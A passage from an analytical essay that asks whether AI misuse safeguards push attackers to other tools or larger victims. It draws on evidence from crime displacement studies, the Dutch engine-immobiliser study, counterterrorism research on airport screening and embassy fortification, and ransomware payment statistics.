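If both areas had followed the trend in the comparison area, the neighbourhood would have had about 214 crimes and the buffer area about 184. The project therefore prevented about 104 crimes in the neighbourhood and another 27 in the buffer area. The quotient is the second number divided by the first, or 26 percent.

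A positive quotient indicates diffusion of benefits, and a value above 1 means that the buffer area gained more than the project area. A negative quotient indicates displacement. If the Lancashire buffer area had recorded 236 crimes instead of 157, the quotient would have been −0.5, and displacement would have cancelled half of the gain. At about 288 crimes, it would have been −1, and displacement would have cancelled all of the gain. A quotient below −1 means that the project left the two areas worse off overall. These readings apply only if crime in the project area fell relative to the comparison area, because the quotient is also positive when crime in both the project area and the buffer area rises relative to the comparison area.

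Guerette and Bowers could calculate overall results for 13 studies. When crime moved to nearby places, it tended to rise there by less than it fell in the project area, so the projects were still worthwhile.

Bowers and colleagues found much the same for policing. They reviewed 44 studies of hotspot patrols, crackdowns and similar measures, and combined the results of the 16 that had usable counts for all three kinds of area. Many studies reported several results, so the team calculated one average from the most favourable results and another from the least favourable. Crime was about 28 percent lower than expected where the police acted and 12 percent lower nearby in the favourable average, compared with 13 percent and 4 percent in the unfavourable one. The 4 percent difference could be due to chance. The five randomised trials, which give the most reliable evidence of cause and effect,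 showed reductions of about 25 percent where the police acted and 13 percent nearby.

On average, crime in nearby areas did not change when the police simply put more officers on the street. It fell slightly when they studied the causes of a local problem and tailored their response to it, but the difference between the two approaches could be due to chance.

An AI safeguard covers everyone who uses a product, so programmes that cover a few streets may be a poor comparison. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) reviewed 43 studies of programmes in medium-sized and large areas. Crime fell significantly in the 20 studies it could combine, with no significant displacement or diffusion overall.

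### The engine immobiliser

Most of these studies count crimes by place. Research on car theft is more relevant to high-value targets because it shows how one security measure affected thefts of cheap and expensive cars.

An electronic engine immobiliser blocks a car's electrical circuits unless the key is in the ignition, so thieves can't start the engine by hot-wiring it. The European Union required one in every new passenger car from October 1998. Manufacturers adapted early, and the share of new Dutch cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20 percent in 1994 to 100 percent in 1998.

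*The Engine Immobilizer* (Van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) used the EU rule as a natural experiment. The effect of a security device is normally hard to measure because people who expect theft are more likely to buy one. Under the rule, whether a car had an immobilizer depended on its year of manufacture instead of its risk of theft. Immobilizers also became standard in different models in different years, between 1995 and 1998, which helped to separate their effect from that of other changes in car design.

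The two economists had records of every car stolen in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008, and studied 24 common models. Each of their 3,597 data points is the theft rate for one model of one age in one year, such as six-year-old Volkswagen Golfs in 2001. Their analysis accounted for differences between calendar years, ages, car models and years of manufacture.

According to the working paper, thieves stole cars with an engine immobiliser 72 percent less often than comparable cars without one. But part of this gap arose because thieves turned to unprotected cars, which they stole 26 percent more often than before. With that shift taken into account, the estimated reduction in theft is 46 percent, or "some 50 percent" in the paper's summary. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), gives 40 percent.

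Some of the difference may come from how the working paper calculates percentages. It estimates effects on the logarithm of the theft rate and treats them directly as percentage changes, which overstates large reductions. Converted exactly, its 46 percent reduction becomes 37 percent, close to the published figure, and its 72 percent reduction becomes 51 percent. The 26 percent increase for unprotected cars becomes 30 percent, though the data are compatible with anything from almost no increase to one about twice as large.

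The cars without the device were the older ones, which are usually worth less. Displacement in this case therefore probably ran towards cheaper targets, although the paper doesn't break the shift down by price. Expensive cars seem to have benefited least from the device:

| Type of car | Example | Reduction in theft, as reported | Reduction after exact conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| City car | Renault Twingo | 68% | 49% |
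| Economy | Opel Corsa | 75% | 53% |
| Compact | Volkswagen Golf | 34% | 29% |
| Mid-size | BMW 3-series | 31% | 27% |
| Executive | Mercedes E-class | 16% | 15% |

The estimate for executive cars comes from two models and is too imprecise to rule out zero effect. It may also be too low. Manufacturers fitted the device to premium cars first, so some of the expensive cars in the unprotected group probably had one. Luxury and sports cars, which thieves steal relatively often, are missing from the study because few people own them.

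Taken at face value, these figures show a composition effect. Before the device became standard, thieves stole nearly new executive cars about four times as often as nearly new city cars. Applying the reductions in the last column raises that ratio to almost seven. A stolen car is then more likely than before to be an expensive one, even though owners of expensive cars are slightly less likely to have them stolen.

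Van Ours and Vollaard think the difference lies in who steals which cars. People who take a cheap car for a joyride, or to get home after a night out, want one that is easy to steal, and many gave up. Professionals stole keys from homes, showrooms and restaurant coats, or hauled cars away on flatbed trucks. After about ten years, thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics, which takes preparation and technical knowledge that occasional thieves lack. Motorcycle theft continued to fall throughout, so thieves don't seem to have switched to motorcycles in large numbers.

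The device was still good value. According to the published article, manufacturers had to fit it to 34 cars at €50 each to prevent one theft, for a total of €1,700. The working paper cites an estimate that a vehicle theft costs society about €6,600. Other countries probably benefited too, since Farrell and Brown (2016) list studies linking better vehicle security to falling car theft in Australia, England and Wales, Germany and the United States.

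But a measure that mainly protects low-value targets prevents much more of the total loss when high-value targets aren't worth much more. The most expensive model in the Dutch study cost €49,000 and the cheapest €8,500, a ratio of less than six to one. The cyber insurance claims described earlier differ by a factor of thousands. Preventing thefts of cheap cars like the Twingo therefore removes a considerable part of the losses from car theft, but preventing the same proportion of small cyberattacks would remove very little of the losses from cybercrime.

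### What incident counts can miss

A quotient based on the number of incidents can look excellent even when displacement cancels the whole benefit. In the hypothetical market from the previous section, that happened when ten of the 10,000 deterred attackers moved to the largest victims. If we treat the small victims as the project area and the large ones as the buffer area, and assume no change in the general trend, the quotient for attempts is 10 ÷ −10,000, or −0.001. Almost any evaluator would report that displacement was negligible, although the quotient for expected harm is −1.

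Ordinary crime studies cannot detect a shift that small. The Lancashire project prevented about 104 crimes in its neighbourhood, so if one in every 1,000 prevented crimes had been replaced by a much worse one, the expected number of worse crimes would have been about 0.1. Evaluators can weight each crime by its harm, as Wheeler (2020) does for a related test in *Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights*. But CREST notes that the studies in its review seldom compared the harm prevented with the harm displaced.

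Four of the 16 studies that Bowers and colleagues combined dealt with gun crime, gang violence or other violent crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes police patrols in Kansas City that reduced gun crime without moving it to nearby areas, and a redesigned trolley stop in San Diego where robberies and assaults fell without violence rising at other stops. CREST mentions an outreach programme after which shootings also fell among gangs the programme hadn't worked with. These results count against the idea that serious offenders always find another way to commit crimes.

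These projects don't settle what happens when a measure mostly blocks minor offences, because each was aimed at serious crime from the start. Only a few cases help show whether petty offenders then move to more valuable targets. New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, and crimes there fell with no sign that the robbers had switched to banks, a richer target. Under a scheme for marking property in homes, burglaries of homes fell but burglaries of businesses rose. This was the only example of target displacement in the review that CREST describes. The businesses may have been more valuable targets, but CREST gives no figures for what the burglars took.

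When offenders switch crimes, some may move to less serious ones and others to more serious ones. After one project installed burglary security devices, thefts of vehicles and bicycles rose, and so did robbery, which is usually more serious than burglary because the robber confronts the victim. A count of all crimes would have given a bicycle theft and a robbery equal weight.

The port of Rotterdam is an example of a target valuable enough to justify almost any effort. After the port improved its physical security and access controls, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking. They passed information or access cards to smugglers, or helped them get around security checks. Tiered access to AI models could fail in the same way if criminals recruit someone who works at a vetted organisation.

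### Setting a starting expectation for AI safeguards

The averages from crime research combine very different offenders. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says that displacement depends on how motivated offenders are, how familiar they are with the alternatives and how many opportunities are within reach. Career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely to look for an alternative, while opportunists tend to stop. After street closures and intensive policing at a prostitution market in London, many of the women left the trade, which they had entered because it was an easy way to earn money. Someone who asks a chatbot for a phishing email on a whim may well give up if it refuses, but a ransomware crew with salaries to pay probably won't.

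Switching is also usually easier for AI users than for burglars. A burglar who moves to another town has to learn its streets, escape routes and routines, while someone who switches to another chatbot can often paste in the same request. Route substitution should therefore be more common among AI users than in the crime studies, where Guerette and Bowers found a change of method in 22 percent of observations.

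However, familiarity makes retargeting less likely. Offenders tend to choose targets and methods similar to those they already know, so a blocked fraudster is more likely to target another small shop than a hospital chain. This is only a tendency, and a few exceptions could outweigh it.

Locks and immobilisers are also forms of target hardening, which protects particular victims and leaves others exposed. An AI safeguard removes a tool, so attackers can get around it by switching tools and keep the same victims. In the Dutch study, thieves had fewer easy alternatives over time as unprotected cars went to the scrapyard. But people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it, and developers continue to release better ones, so displacement to other models could grow over time instead of fading.

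Evaluators can easily miss displacement. Offenders may move to places that share no data or to crimes that victims rarely report, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that published results may therefore underestimate displacement. Even motivated offenders need time to learn new methods, so a study that stops after a few months may record a success that doesn't last. Thieves took about ten years to defeat the immobiliser electronically. Jailbreaks usually appear much faster, but learning to attack a better-defended victim could still take longer than a typical evaluation.

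A reasonable starting guess for the total number of attacks is a quotient between 0 and −0.5. If a safeguard prevents 500 attacks through the developer's own model, there would be 250 to 500 fewer attacks overall. The crime reviews alone would justify a value around zero or slightly above it, but the range extends down to −0.5 because AI users can easily change tools. This range is a judgement, and data on what blocked users did next would give a better estimate.

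Crime research doesn't support a similar range for severe attacks. The immobiliser study suggests that severe attacks would fall by a smaller percentage than minor ones. The burglaries of businesses suggest that severe attacks could increase, but one case can't show how likely that is. Terrorism research is more useful here because it includes the number of people killed in each attack.

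## Whether protecting targets made terrorist attacks deadlier

Counterterrorism is the closest tested parallel to the worry about AI safeguards. Terrorists are more determined than most burglars, and researchers can use death counts to check whether a measure that reduced the number of attacks also reduced the harm.

Terrorism researchers call displacement "attack transference". In *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) expect it mainly from defensive measures such as guards and barriers, which push terrorists towards methods, places or victims with less protection. Offensive measures such as air raids can cause backlash, in which angry sympathisers join the terrorists or support further attacks. AI safeguards are defensive, so findings about transference apply to them better than findings about backlash. The two effects are hard to separate, because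 governments often defend and retaliate at the same time.

### Metal detectors and fortified embassies

US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) cites an estimate by the economist William Landes that without mandatory screening and the higher risk of arrest, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976 than the 11 that took place.

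Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, examined whether terrorists had switched to other attacks. They used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 and a method called vector autoregression, which predicts the number of attacks of each type from earlier numbers of every type. A simplified version with two types looks like this:

H(t) = a + b × H(t−1) + c × K(t−1) + d × M(t) + chance variation

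H(t) is the number of hijackings in quarter t, K(t−1) is the number of kidnappings in the previous quarter, and M(t) is 0 before the metal detectors and 1 afterwards. Researchers estimate the other terms from the data, including d, the immediate change in hijackings when the detectors arrive. A second equation does the same for kidnappings. If d is negative for hijackings and positive for kidnappings, terrorists may have switched from hijacking to kidnapping.

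The equation includes earlier counts because attacks come in waves, and in a simple before-and-after comparison, the end of a wave that was already fading might look like an effect of the detectors. Because each quarter's count depends partly on earlier ones, the long-run effect is also larger than the immediate one. If d is −3 and half of any change carries over into the next quarter, the eventual fall is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …, or 6 hijackings a quarter.

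Enders and Sandler found that the detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which terrorists seize a building and hold people inside. Kidnapping, like hijacking, can bring a ransom, the release of prisoners and publicity. According to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, kidnappings in the 1970s also caused more casualties than hijackings, so terrorists who only wanted another way to take hostages could have done more harm without meaning to. But incidents involving diplomats became rarer after the detectors arrived, which looks more like diffusion of benefits.

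The United States fortified its embassies in 1976 and again in 1985. In the long run, there were fewer barricade missions and more assassinations, as terrorists attacked diplomats outside the embassy grounds instead. The attackers went after the same kind of victim with a method more likely to kill. This wasn't a move to higher-value targets, because a diplomat is no more valuable outside the embassy than inside it.

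These results have two weaknesses. Enders and Sandler counted attacks rather than following particular groups, so some of the extra kidnappers may never have considered a hijacking. The M(t) term also picks up anything else that changed around the start of 1973. Terrorists killed Israeli athletes at the Munich Olympics in September 1972, and Bandyopadhyay and Sandler mention that Palestinian groups gained recruits afterwards. If those recruits took more hostages, the estimated effect of the metal detectors would include that increase.

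### Combining the evaluations

Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism. Excluding medical research, they found only seven evaluations that were at least moderately rigorous. These contained 86 findings. The table shows the average change in events per period, usually a quarter, for three kinds of measure.

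| Measure | Events counted | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport screening | Hijackings | −6.25 | −8.79 to −3.14 |
| Airport screening | Other terrorism | +6.75 | 3.68 to 9.82 |
| Airport screening | Both | −0.96 | −2.91 to 1.00 |
| Protecting embassies and diplomats | All types studied | −0.45 | −2.17 to 1.27 |
| Military retaliation, short run | All types studied | +15.33 | 3.46 to 27.2 |

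The first two rows nearly cancel out, but these averages can't confirm that terrorists replaced each hijacking with one other attack. The 6.75 averages findings about bombings, hostage-taking and other outcomes, some of which overlap. If several types of attack each rose by that much, the total increase would have been larger than the fall in hijackings. Enders did find a one-for-one switch, according to the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*.

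The confidence intervals are probably also too narrow, because they were calculated as if the findings were independent. Most of the findings rely on the same chronology of terrorist events, and Enders co-wrote three of the five studies of airport screening. In addition, some studies counted attacks by month and others by quarter. Lum and colleagues therefore describe their averages as illustrative.

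A later study by the same two economists found that attacks that killed or injured people were among the types that increased after airport screening began. This is the best evidence that a defensive measure raised the number of deadly attacks, and not just their share of all attacks. But the study's data began in 1970, so they covered only three years before screening, compared with more than two decades after.

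The embassy result conflicts with Enders and Sandler less than it seems to, because the average effect across all types of attack can be close to zero when barricade missions fall and assassinations rise. The findings on airports also depend on which attacks are counted. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that evaluates crime prevention programmes, rates airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings, although its effect on hijackings and other terrorism combined was not significant.

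### Which hijackers gave up

Many hijackers in the early 1970s weren't terrorists. Some wanted a ransom, and others wanted a free flight to Cuba. Dugan and colleagues compared these hijackers with terrorists, using data on more than 800 attempts before 1986. They estimated how much the security measures of early 1973 reduced the hazard of a new attempt, which is roughly the rate of attempts.

The published coefficients of −0.996 and −0.644 correspond to a 63 percent fall in the hazard for non-terrorist hijackings and a 47 percent fall for terrorist ones. Only the first result was statistically significant. This does not establish that the measures deterred ordinary hijackers but not terrorists, as Dugan and colleagues conclude, because the data include only 123 terrorist hijackings and the estimate for them is compatible with anything from a 76 percent fall to a 17 percent rise. The difference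 between the two groups could easily be due to chance, and Dugan and colleagues themselves acknowledge that their results offer only weak support for the idea that terrorists respond less.

If the estimates are right, the two reductions would have a composition effect. Terrorists made about 15 percent of the attempts in the data, and the reductions would raise that share to about 20 percent, even though the number of terrorist hijackings would fall by almost half.

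After the 1973 measures, the estimated chance that a hijacking would succeed on flights leaving US airports fell from 30 to 5 percent. The measures therefore resembled a safeguard that takes away a capability, rather than one that only adds effort. But Dugan and colleagues could not separate the effect of the detectors from the effects of a new agreement between Cuba and the United States and extra police at checkpoints, because all three began within weeks of each other.

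### Three tests of whether attacks became deadlier

The criminologists Hsu and McDowall studied whether attacks on fortified targets are deadlier, as the University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* (2017) describes. Terrorists might respond to stronger defences by using bigger bombs. Hsu and McDowall then worked with Vásquez on two studies of the effects of security measures introduced after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (2018) tested whether better security inside the United States had pushed terrorists towards American targets abroad. *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (2020) tested whether attacks on those targets had become deadlier.

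| Study | Data | Design | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1970–2001 | Effect of extra security on attacks against aviation and US diplomatic targets | Attacks with at least one casualty other than a terrorist | No increase |
| 2018 | 1994–2013 | Before and after September 2001, using vector autoregression | Number of attacks on US targets at home and abroad | Both fell |
| 2020 | 1994–2013 | Before and after September 2001, with attacks on non-US targets as a control | Share of attacks on US targets abroad that killed someone | Rose from 23% to about 64% |

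The 2017 result is evidence against the idea that attackers respond to stronger defences with more violence, at least at the protected targets. But the threshold was only one casualty, so a grenade that injures one guard counts the same as a truck bomb that kills two hundred people. The worst attacks could therefore have become worse without affecting the result.

Terrorists seem to save some of their most violent methods for well-protected targets. *Suicide Attacks and Hard Targets* analyses tens of thousands of attacks between 1970 and 2016 and finds that militants use suicide attacks more often, and more successfully, against hard targets than against soft ones. The study compares kinds of target, so it doesn't show that fortifying a particular building attracts suicide bombers.

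In the 2018 study, attacks on American targets fell significantly inside and outside the United States. Hsu and colleagues explain that most foreign groups hostile to the United States are busy with conflicts at home, where they mainly attack non-American targets. Few have operated in other countries, so most had few attacks to shift elsewhere when the United States became harder to attack. The study counted attacks, so it can't show whether they killed more people.

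The 2020 study found the opposite change. The share of attacks on US targets abroad that killed someone rose by 41 percentage points, while the shares that caused only injuries or no casualties fell. A higher share doesn't necessarily mean more fatal attacks. Suppose 23 of 100 attacks before September 2001 were fatal, and 64 percent were fatal over a similar period afterwards. The number of fatal attacks would rise to 32 if there were 50 attacks in the later period, stay at about 23 if there were 36, and fall to 16 if there were 25. With 36 attacks, the fatal share would have risen only because there were fewer nonfatal attacks.

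The fall in attacks abroad found in 2018 doesn't show which of these happened, because a fall of 30 percent and a fall of 80 percent could both be statistically significant. Hsu and colleagues had proposed that counterterrorism might reduce attacks to only the most lethal or cost-effective ones. Their result fits that prediction, but it also fits a real increase in fatal attacks.

More than half of the rise in the fatal share depends on attacks in Iraq and Afghanistan. Without them, Hsu and colleagues report a smaller but still statistically significant increase of 18 percent, which probably also means percentage points. If the fatal share again started at about 23 percent, the number of fatal attacks would stay the same if total attacks fell by 44 percent. With both countries included, total attacks would have to fall by 64 percent. A composition effect is therefore more plausible outside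 the war zones.

### Other explanations for the deadlier attacks

Terrorists may have become more willing to kill for reasons unrelated to security. After the Cold War, the number of incidents fell but each was more likely to kill or injure someone, according to the US National Science Foundation's description of work by Enders and Sandler. They attribute this partly to the growing role of religious groups and amateurs, and partly to how governments responded to threats.

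The control series is some evidence against a worldwide change in ideology. If terrorists everywhere had become more willing to kill, the share of fatal attacks should also have risen for non-American targets, but Hsu and colleagues found no significant change there. Groups that hated the United States may still have become more willing to kill, and al-Qaeda's campaign and the American response to it could have caused that change.

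Backlash is harder to rule out as an explanation. After September 2001, the United States tightened security at home, invaded two countries and hunted terrorists abroad. Hsu and colleagues treat all of this as one intervention, so they can't tell how much of the change came from protecting targets. The wars also put many Americans within reach of armed insurgents, which could have raised the share of attacks that were fatal even if nobody was seeking revenge.

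The US air raid on Libya in 1986 provoked a backlash of more but milder attacks. Attacks on American and British targets jumped for about three months and returned to their previous average within about a year, according to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler. Lum and colleagues note that the increase consisted mainly of threats, minor bombings and other incidents without casualties. Attacks after 2001, by contrast, became deadlier on average, perhaps because a long occupation provokes a different response from a single night of bombing.

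*The Strategic Calculus of Terrorism* (Clauset, Heger and colleagues, 2010) uses the Israeli–Palestinian conflict to argue that terrorists' choice of methods depends on public opinion and competition between groups, as well as on what governments do. A group might switch to deadlier attacks to outdo a rival, and researchers who look only for the effects of security measures could mistake this for transference.

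The most serious attacks are also too rare for most statistical tests. The attacks of 11 September killed almost 3,000 people, more than three times as many as the later attacks in Madrid, Beslan, London, Mumbai and Paris combined. The results of a study of total deaths would depend heavily on them, but a study of the share of attacks that were fatal would give them no more weight than a few shootings with one victim each.

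Dugan and colleagues found no hijackings that began in the United States between 1991 and 1999, so someone who judged airport security by that count in 2000 would have thought it excellent. A year later, hijackers carried out the deadliest attack in the data. Under the definition the US aviation authority used, those hijackings count as failures because the hijackers didn't reach a destination and get away. This doesn't show that screening caused the attack, but it does show that we can infer little about the risk of rare, extreme harm from a long period without hijackings.

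### What applies to attackers who want money

The most useful lesson for AI safeguards is that attackers look for another way to achieve the same purpose. Terrorists who could no longer hijack planes had other ways of taking hostages, some of them deadlier. A criminal who loses an AI tool will probably look for another way to get paid, and the harm depends on the method. A gang that can no longer get AI help to lock a hospital's computers might steal patient records and threaten to publish them. Patients would lose their privacy, but the emergency room could stay open. Evaluators should therefore identify the closest substitutes for a blocked use and estimate how harmful each is.

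Terrorists adapted to the detectors over several years, much as car thieves did to the immobiliser. Hijackings became more common again between 1978 and 1981, after terrorists found ways around the detectors, such as plastic guns. Some hijackers of US flights to Cuba threatened to set fire to bottles of liquid they said was flammable.

Terrorists' reasons for killing apply much less to criminals. Deaths bring terrorists attention, but they don't help a ransomware gang get paid and may bring more police. Criminals are more likely to look for victims who can pay. So if stronger security did lead terrorists to plan deadlier attacks, that would be weak evidence that criminals would seek out victims whose failure hurts the public most.

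When terrorists do change targets, they often settle for an easier one. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, cites an al-Qaeda cell in Turkey that gave up on the well-defended US embassy in 2003 and attacked a softer British consulate. *Exploring the Continuum of Lethality* finds that militant Islamists in Europe almost completely avoid well-protected targets, and that their choice of targets becomes less ambitious as planning proceeds. This suggests that obstacles tend to reduce ambition. But a terrorist can kill many people at a soft target such as a crowded street, whereas a criminal who needs a large payment has to find a victim who is both vulnerable and rich, which may be harder.

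The 2018 finding that attacks did not move abroad is less reassuring for AI misuse. Most groups hostile to the United States couldn't easily reach targets in distant countries, and they could keep fighting at home. An online criminal can reach victims in most countries without traveling and needs only one of them to pay.

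## Whether stronger defences moved cybercriminals to larger victims

Ransomware gangs resemble profit-seeking AI users more closely than hijackers do. A gang locks or steals an organisation's data and demands money to restore it or keep it private. Over the past decade, gangs have faced better backups, police raids and victims who refuse to pay. If these obstacles push criminals towards richer victims, the shift should be easier to see in ransomware than in most kinds of crime.

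### Up the market and back down

About ten years ago, gangs were moving from home users to companies. Coveware, which negotiates with gangs on behalf of victims, describes this change in *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) and doesn't mention any new defence on home computers. Access to company networks was plentiful and cheap, and a company could pay far more than a family that wanted its photos back. This first move to larger victims therefore seems to have come from a higher V, the value of success, rather than a higher cost.

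Security companies call the pursuit of large organisations for large ransoms big-game hunting. Businesses responded with better backups, so fewer of them needed to pay to regain access to their files. Gangs then began stealing data as well, so they could threaten to publish it. Many also adopted ransomware-as-a-service, in which developers supply the software and recruit affiliates, who carry out the attacks and keep most of the ransom. This model allowed more attacks but added expenses, because gangs now paid for network access, data storage, websites for leaking data and call centres to harass victims.

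In May 2021, an attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a pipeline that carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. According to summaries of Coveware's past quarterly reports, ransom payments fell that quarter as several prominent attacks drew the US government's attention. Over the following months, Coveware reported, gangs changed tactics because large companies had become harder targets and police pressure was growing. By early 2023, they were moving "back up-market in search of lost profits."

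Police attention during those years made prominent victims riskier to attack than obscure ones, which favoured smaller targets. Victims' refusal to pay had the opposite effect because it reduced the income from attacks of every size, making larger targets more attractive. AI safeguards could shift harm in either direction, depending on whether they are harder to evade when the target is more valuable.

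### The year of the LockBit raid

Police disrupted LockBit, one of the largest ransomware-as-a-service groups, in February 2024. US ransom payments appear to have become smaller that year. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, counted 1,512 ransomware incidents in reports from financial institutions for 2023 and 1,476 for 2024. Total payments fell from about $1.1 billion to the $734 million reported in the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026). The average payment per incident therefore fell from roughly $730,000 to $500,000.

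Victims' revenues show a similar pattern. Black Kite's *Mid-Market Is the Routine Target* (2026) covers 13,336 publicly disclosed incidents at organisations with known revenue in North America and Europe between January 2023 and June 2026. About 73 percent of these victims were mid-market, which Black Kite defines as having annual revenue between $10 million and $1 billion. The study's chapter *Who Gets Hit* divides them into three bands.

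| Victim's annual revenue | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $50 million | 1,171 | 1,391 | 1,821 |
| $50 million to $500 million | 1,023 | 970 | 1,474 |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 126 | 70 | 45 |

In 2024, the number of victims rose by 19 percent in the lowest band and fell by 44 percent in the highest. If police raids caused this, they shifted attacks towards smaller companies, the opposite of what critics of AI safeguards fear. In 2025, the number of victims in the middle band rose by 52 percent, faster than in the lowest, so the shift away from larger companies was partial and brief.

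But the fall in the highest band may have little to do with LockBit. In 2023, a gang called CL0P exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program that many large organisations used, and directly or indirectly affected between 2,000 and 3,000 of them. Its next campaign was much smaller. The 126 victims in that band in 2023 may therefore reflect an unusually bad year for big companies.

Black Kite also reports that the mid-market share of victims stayed between 72 and 75 percent throughout. This doesn't rule out a move to very large victims, because the remaining quarter or so includes both companies with less than $10 million in revenue and companies with more than $1 billion. Attackers could have moved from the smaller companies to the larger ones without changing the mid-market share.

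The number of mid-market victims in health care and social assistance was 2.4 percent lower in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2023, while the total number of mid-market victims rose by 41 percent and the number in construction more than doubled. If gangs had been seeking the victims whose failure hurts the public most, the pattern would probably have been different. However, these figures exclude large hospital groups, which earn more than $1 billion.

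### A median that more than quadrupled

Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) traces payments to gangs through public cryptocurrency records. Total payments fell by 8 percent to about $820 million in 2025, although gangs claimed 50 percent more victims. Only 28 percent of victims paid, but the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556. The higher median may suggest a return to big-game hunting, in which gangs target large organisations.

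Even the 8 percent fall may disappear, because Chainalysis keeps identifying payments after each annual report. Its total for 2024 grew from $813 million to $892 million within a year, and it expects the 2025 total to reach or pass $900 million. The first estimate of payments for 2025 was about 1 percent higher than the first estimate for 2024.

Sources disagree about why the median was higher. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* attributes it to gangs focusing on larger victims. Jackie Koven, who heads cyber threat intelligence at Chainalysis, says in The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025* that a few unusually high payments are a more likely cause than a return to targeting large victims.

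A few outliers can explain a higher average, but they barely move a median. Suppose five victims pay $3,000, $8,000, $13,000, $60,000 and $1 million. The median stays at $13,000 even if the largest payment rises to $50 million. For the median to more than quadruple, the payments in the middle of the range must have changed.

A simpler explanation is that many small payments disappeared. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's payment rate as 63.8 percent for 2024 and 28.8 percent for 2025. If that rate means payments divided by claimed victims, the number of payments fell by about a third, since 1.5 × 28.8 ÷ 63.8 is 0.68. The total paid fell by only 8 percent, so the average payment rose by about 36 percent. If mostly small payments had disappeared, we would expect the median to rise much faster than the average.

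If the missing third were all the smallest payments, the median would rise to $59,556 as long as a third of the payments in 2024 were already above that amount. This composition effect wouldn't require anyone to attack a larger company. Koven would then be right that big-game hunting hadn't returned, though for a different reason. In any case, $60,000 is a small ransom for a large company.

Corsin Camichel, whose service eCrime.ch supplied the count of claimed victims, sees fewer large intrusions and more attacks on small and medium-sized companies. This is consistent with the drop in small payments if far fewer of those companies paid.

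### Two kinds of attack in Coveware's cases

Coveware's cases include evidence for and against a move to larger victims. In late 2025, it described two types of gang. Some, such as Akira, attacked large numbers of mid-sized companies at low cost, asked for modest ransoms and got paid more often than average. Others spent much more on breaking into large companies and demanded larger ransoms, but got paid less often.

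Coveware expected falling profits to push gangs towards the second approach. It reasoned that bribing employees and deceiving help desks cost more than exploiting known software flaws, so gangs using the costlier methods would need victims who could pay large ransoms. It therefore predicted more attacks on "white whale" organisations. This is close to the choice rule's prediction that higher costs raise the minimum value of a worthwhile victim.

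The next year's payments don't clearly support the forecast. In this table, the figures marked "about" come from the percentage changes that Coveware published.

| Quarter | Average payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | About $1.1 million | About $400,000 |
| July to September 2025 | $376,941 | $140,000 |
| October to December 2025 | $591,988 | $325,000 |
| January to March 2026 | About $680,000 | About $300,000 |
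| April to June 2026 | $1,880,612 | $150,000 |
| July to September 2026 | $1,025,278 | $400,000 |

In the latest quarter, the median ransom payment rose by 167 percent while the average fell by 45 percent. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) interprets this as opportunistic gangs demanding more from mid-sized companies, while large companies refuse to pay multimillion-dollar ransoms if their systems still work. But the rise only returned the median to its mid-2025 level, after it had twice fallen by more than half.

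Small samples explain much of this volatility. The percentages in Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised*, which covers the second quarter of 2026, are all consistent with a total of 99 cases. The share of clients who paid fell to a record low, below the 23 percent of late 2025, so the quarter's median payment is probably based on about 20 payments. One gang's campaign can change a figure based on so few payments, and law firms' payments to a group called Silent Ransom sharply raised that quarter's average.

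The mix of gangs also changed. Akira, which specialises in small ransoms, accounted for 34 percent of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, Akira was no longer among the most active groups, and no group had more than 6 percent of cases. Akira's decline would raise the typical payment even if every other gang behaved as before.

The size of Coveware's clients is better evidence of a shift to larger victims. The median victim had about 285 employees in the second quarter of 2025 and 750 a year later. Companies with more than 10,000 employees made up 19 percent of cases in the second quarter of 2026, up from the previous quarter. But 76 percent of victims had between 11 and 10,000 employees, and Coveware concluded that the pattern still looked more like repeatable attacks at scale than attacks aimed only at large organisations ("big-game hunting").

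### Why the payment figures disagree

Other datasets also differ. Sophos (2026), a security company, surveyed organisations in 17 countries that had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. The median payment was $769,000, down from $1 million in the previous survey. Arete, which responds to attacks for its clients, reports that the median payment rose in each of the first three quarters of 2025 while the share of victims paying fell. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, describes a third pattern, found by the security company GuidePoint.

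| Source | Whose payments it covers | Share who paid | Size of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | Gangs' identified cryptocurrency wallets, 2025 | 28% | Median $59,556, up from $12,738 |
| Coveware | Its clients, third quarter of 2026 | Slightly over 20% | Median $400,000, up from $150,000 a quarter earlier |
| Hinton | 29 GuidePoint negotiations, third quarter of 2026 | Just under 21% | Average $321,000, up from $240,000 a year earlier |
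| Sophos | Surveyed organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, early 2026 | 48% of those with encrypted data | Median $769,000, down from $1 million |

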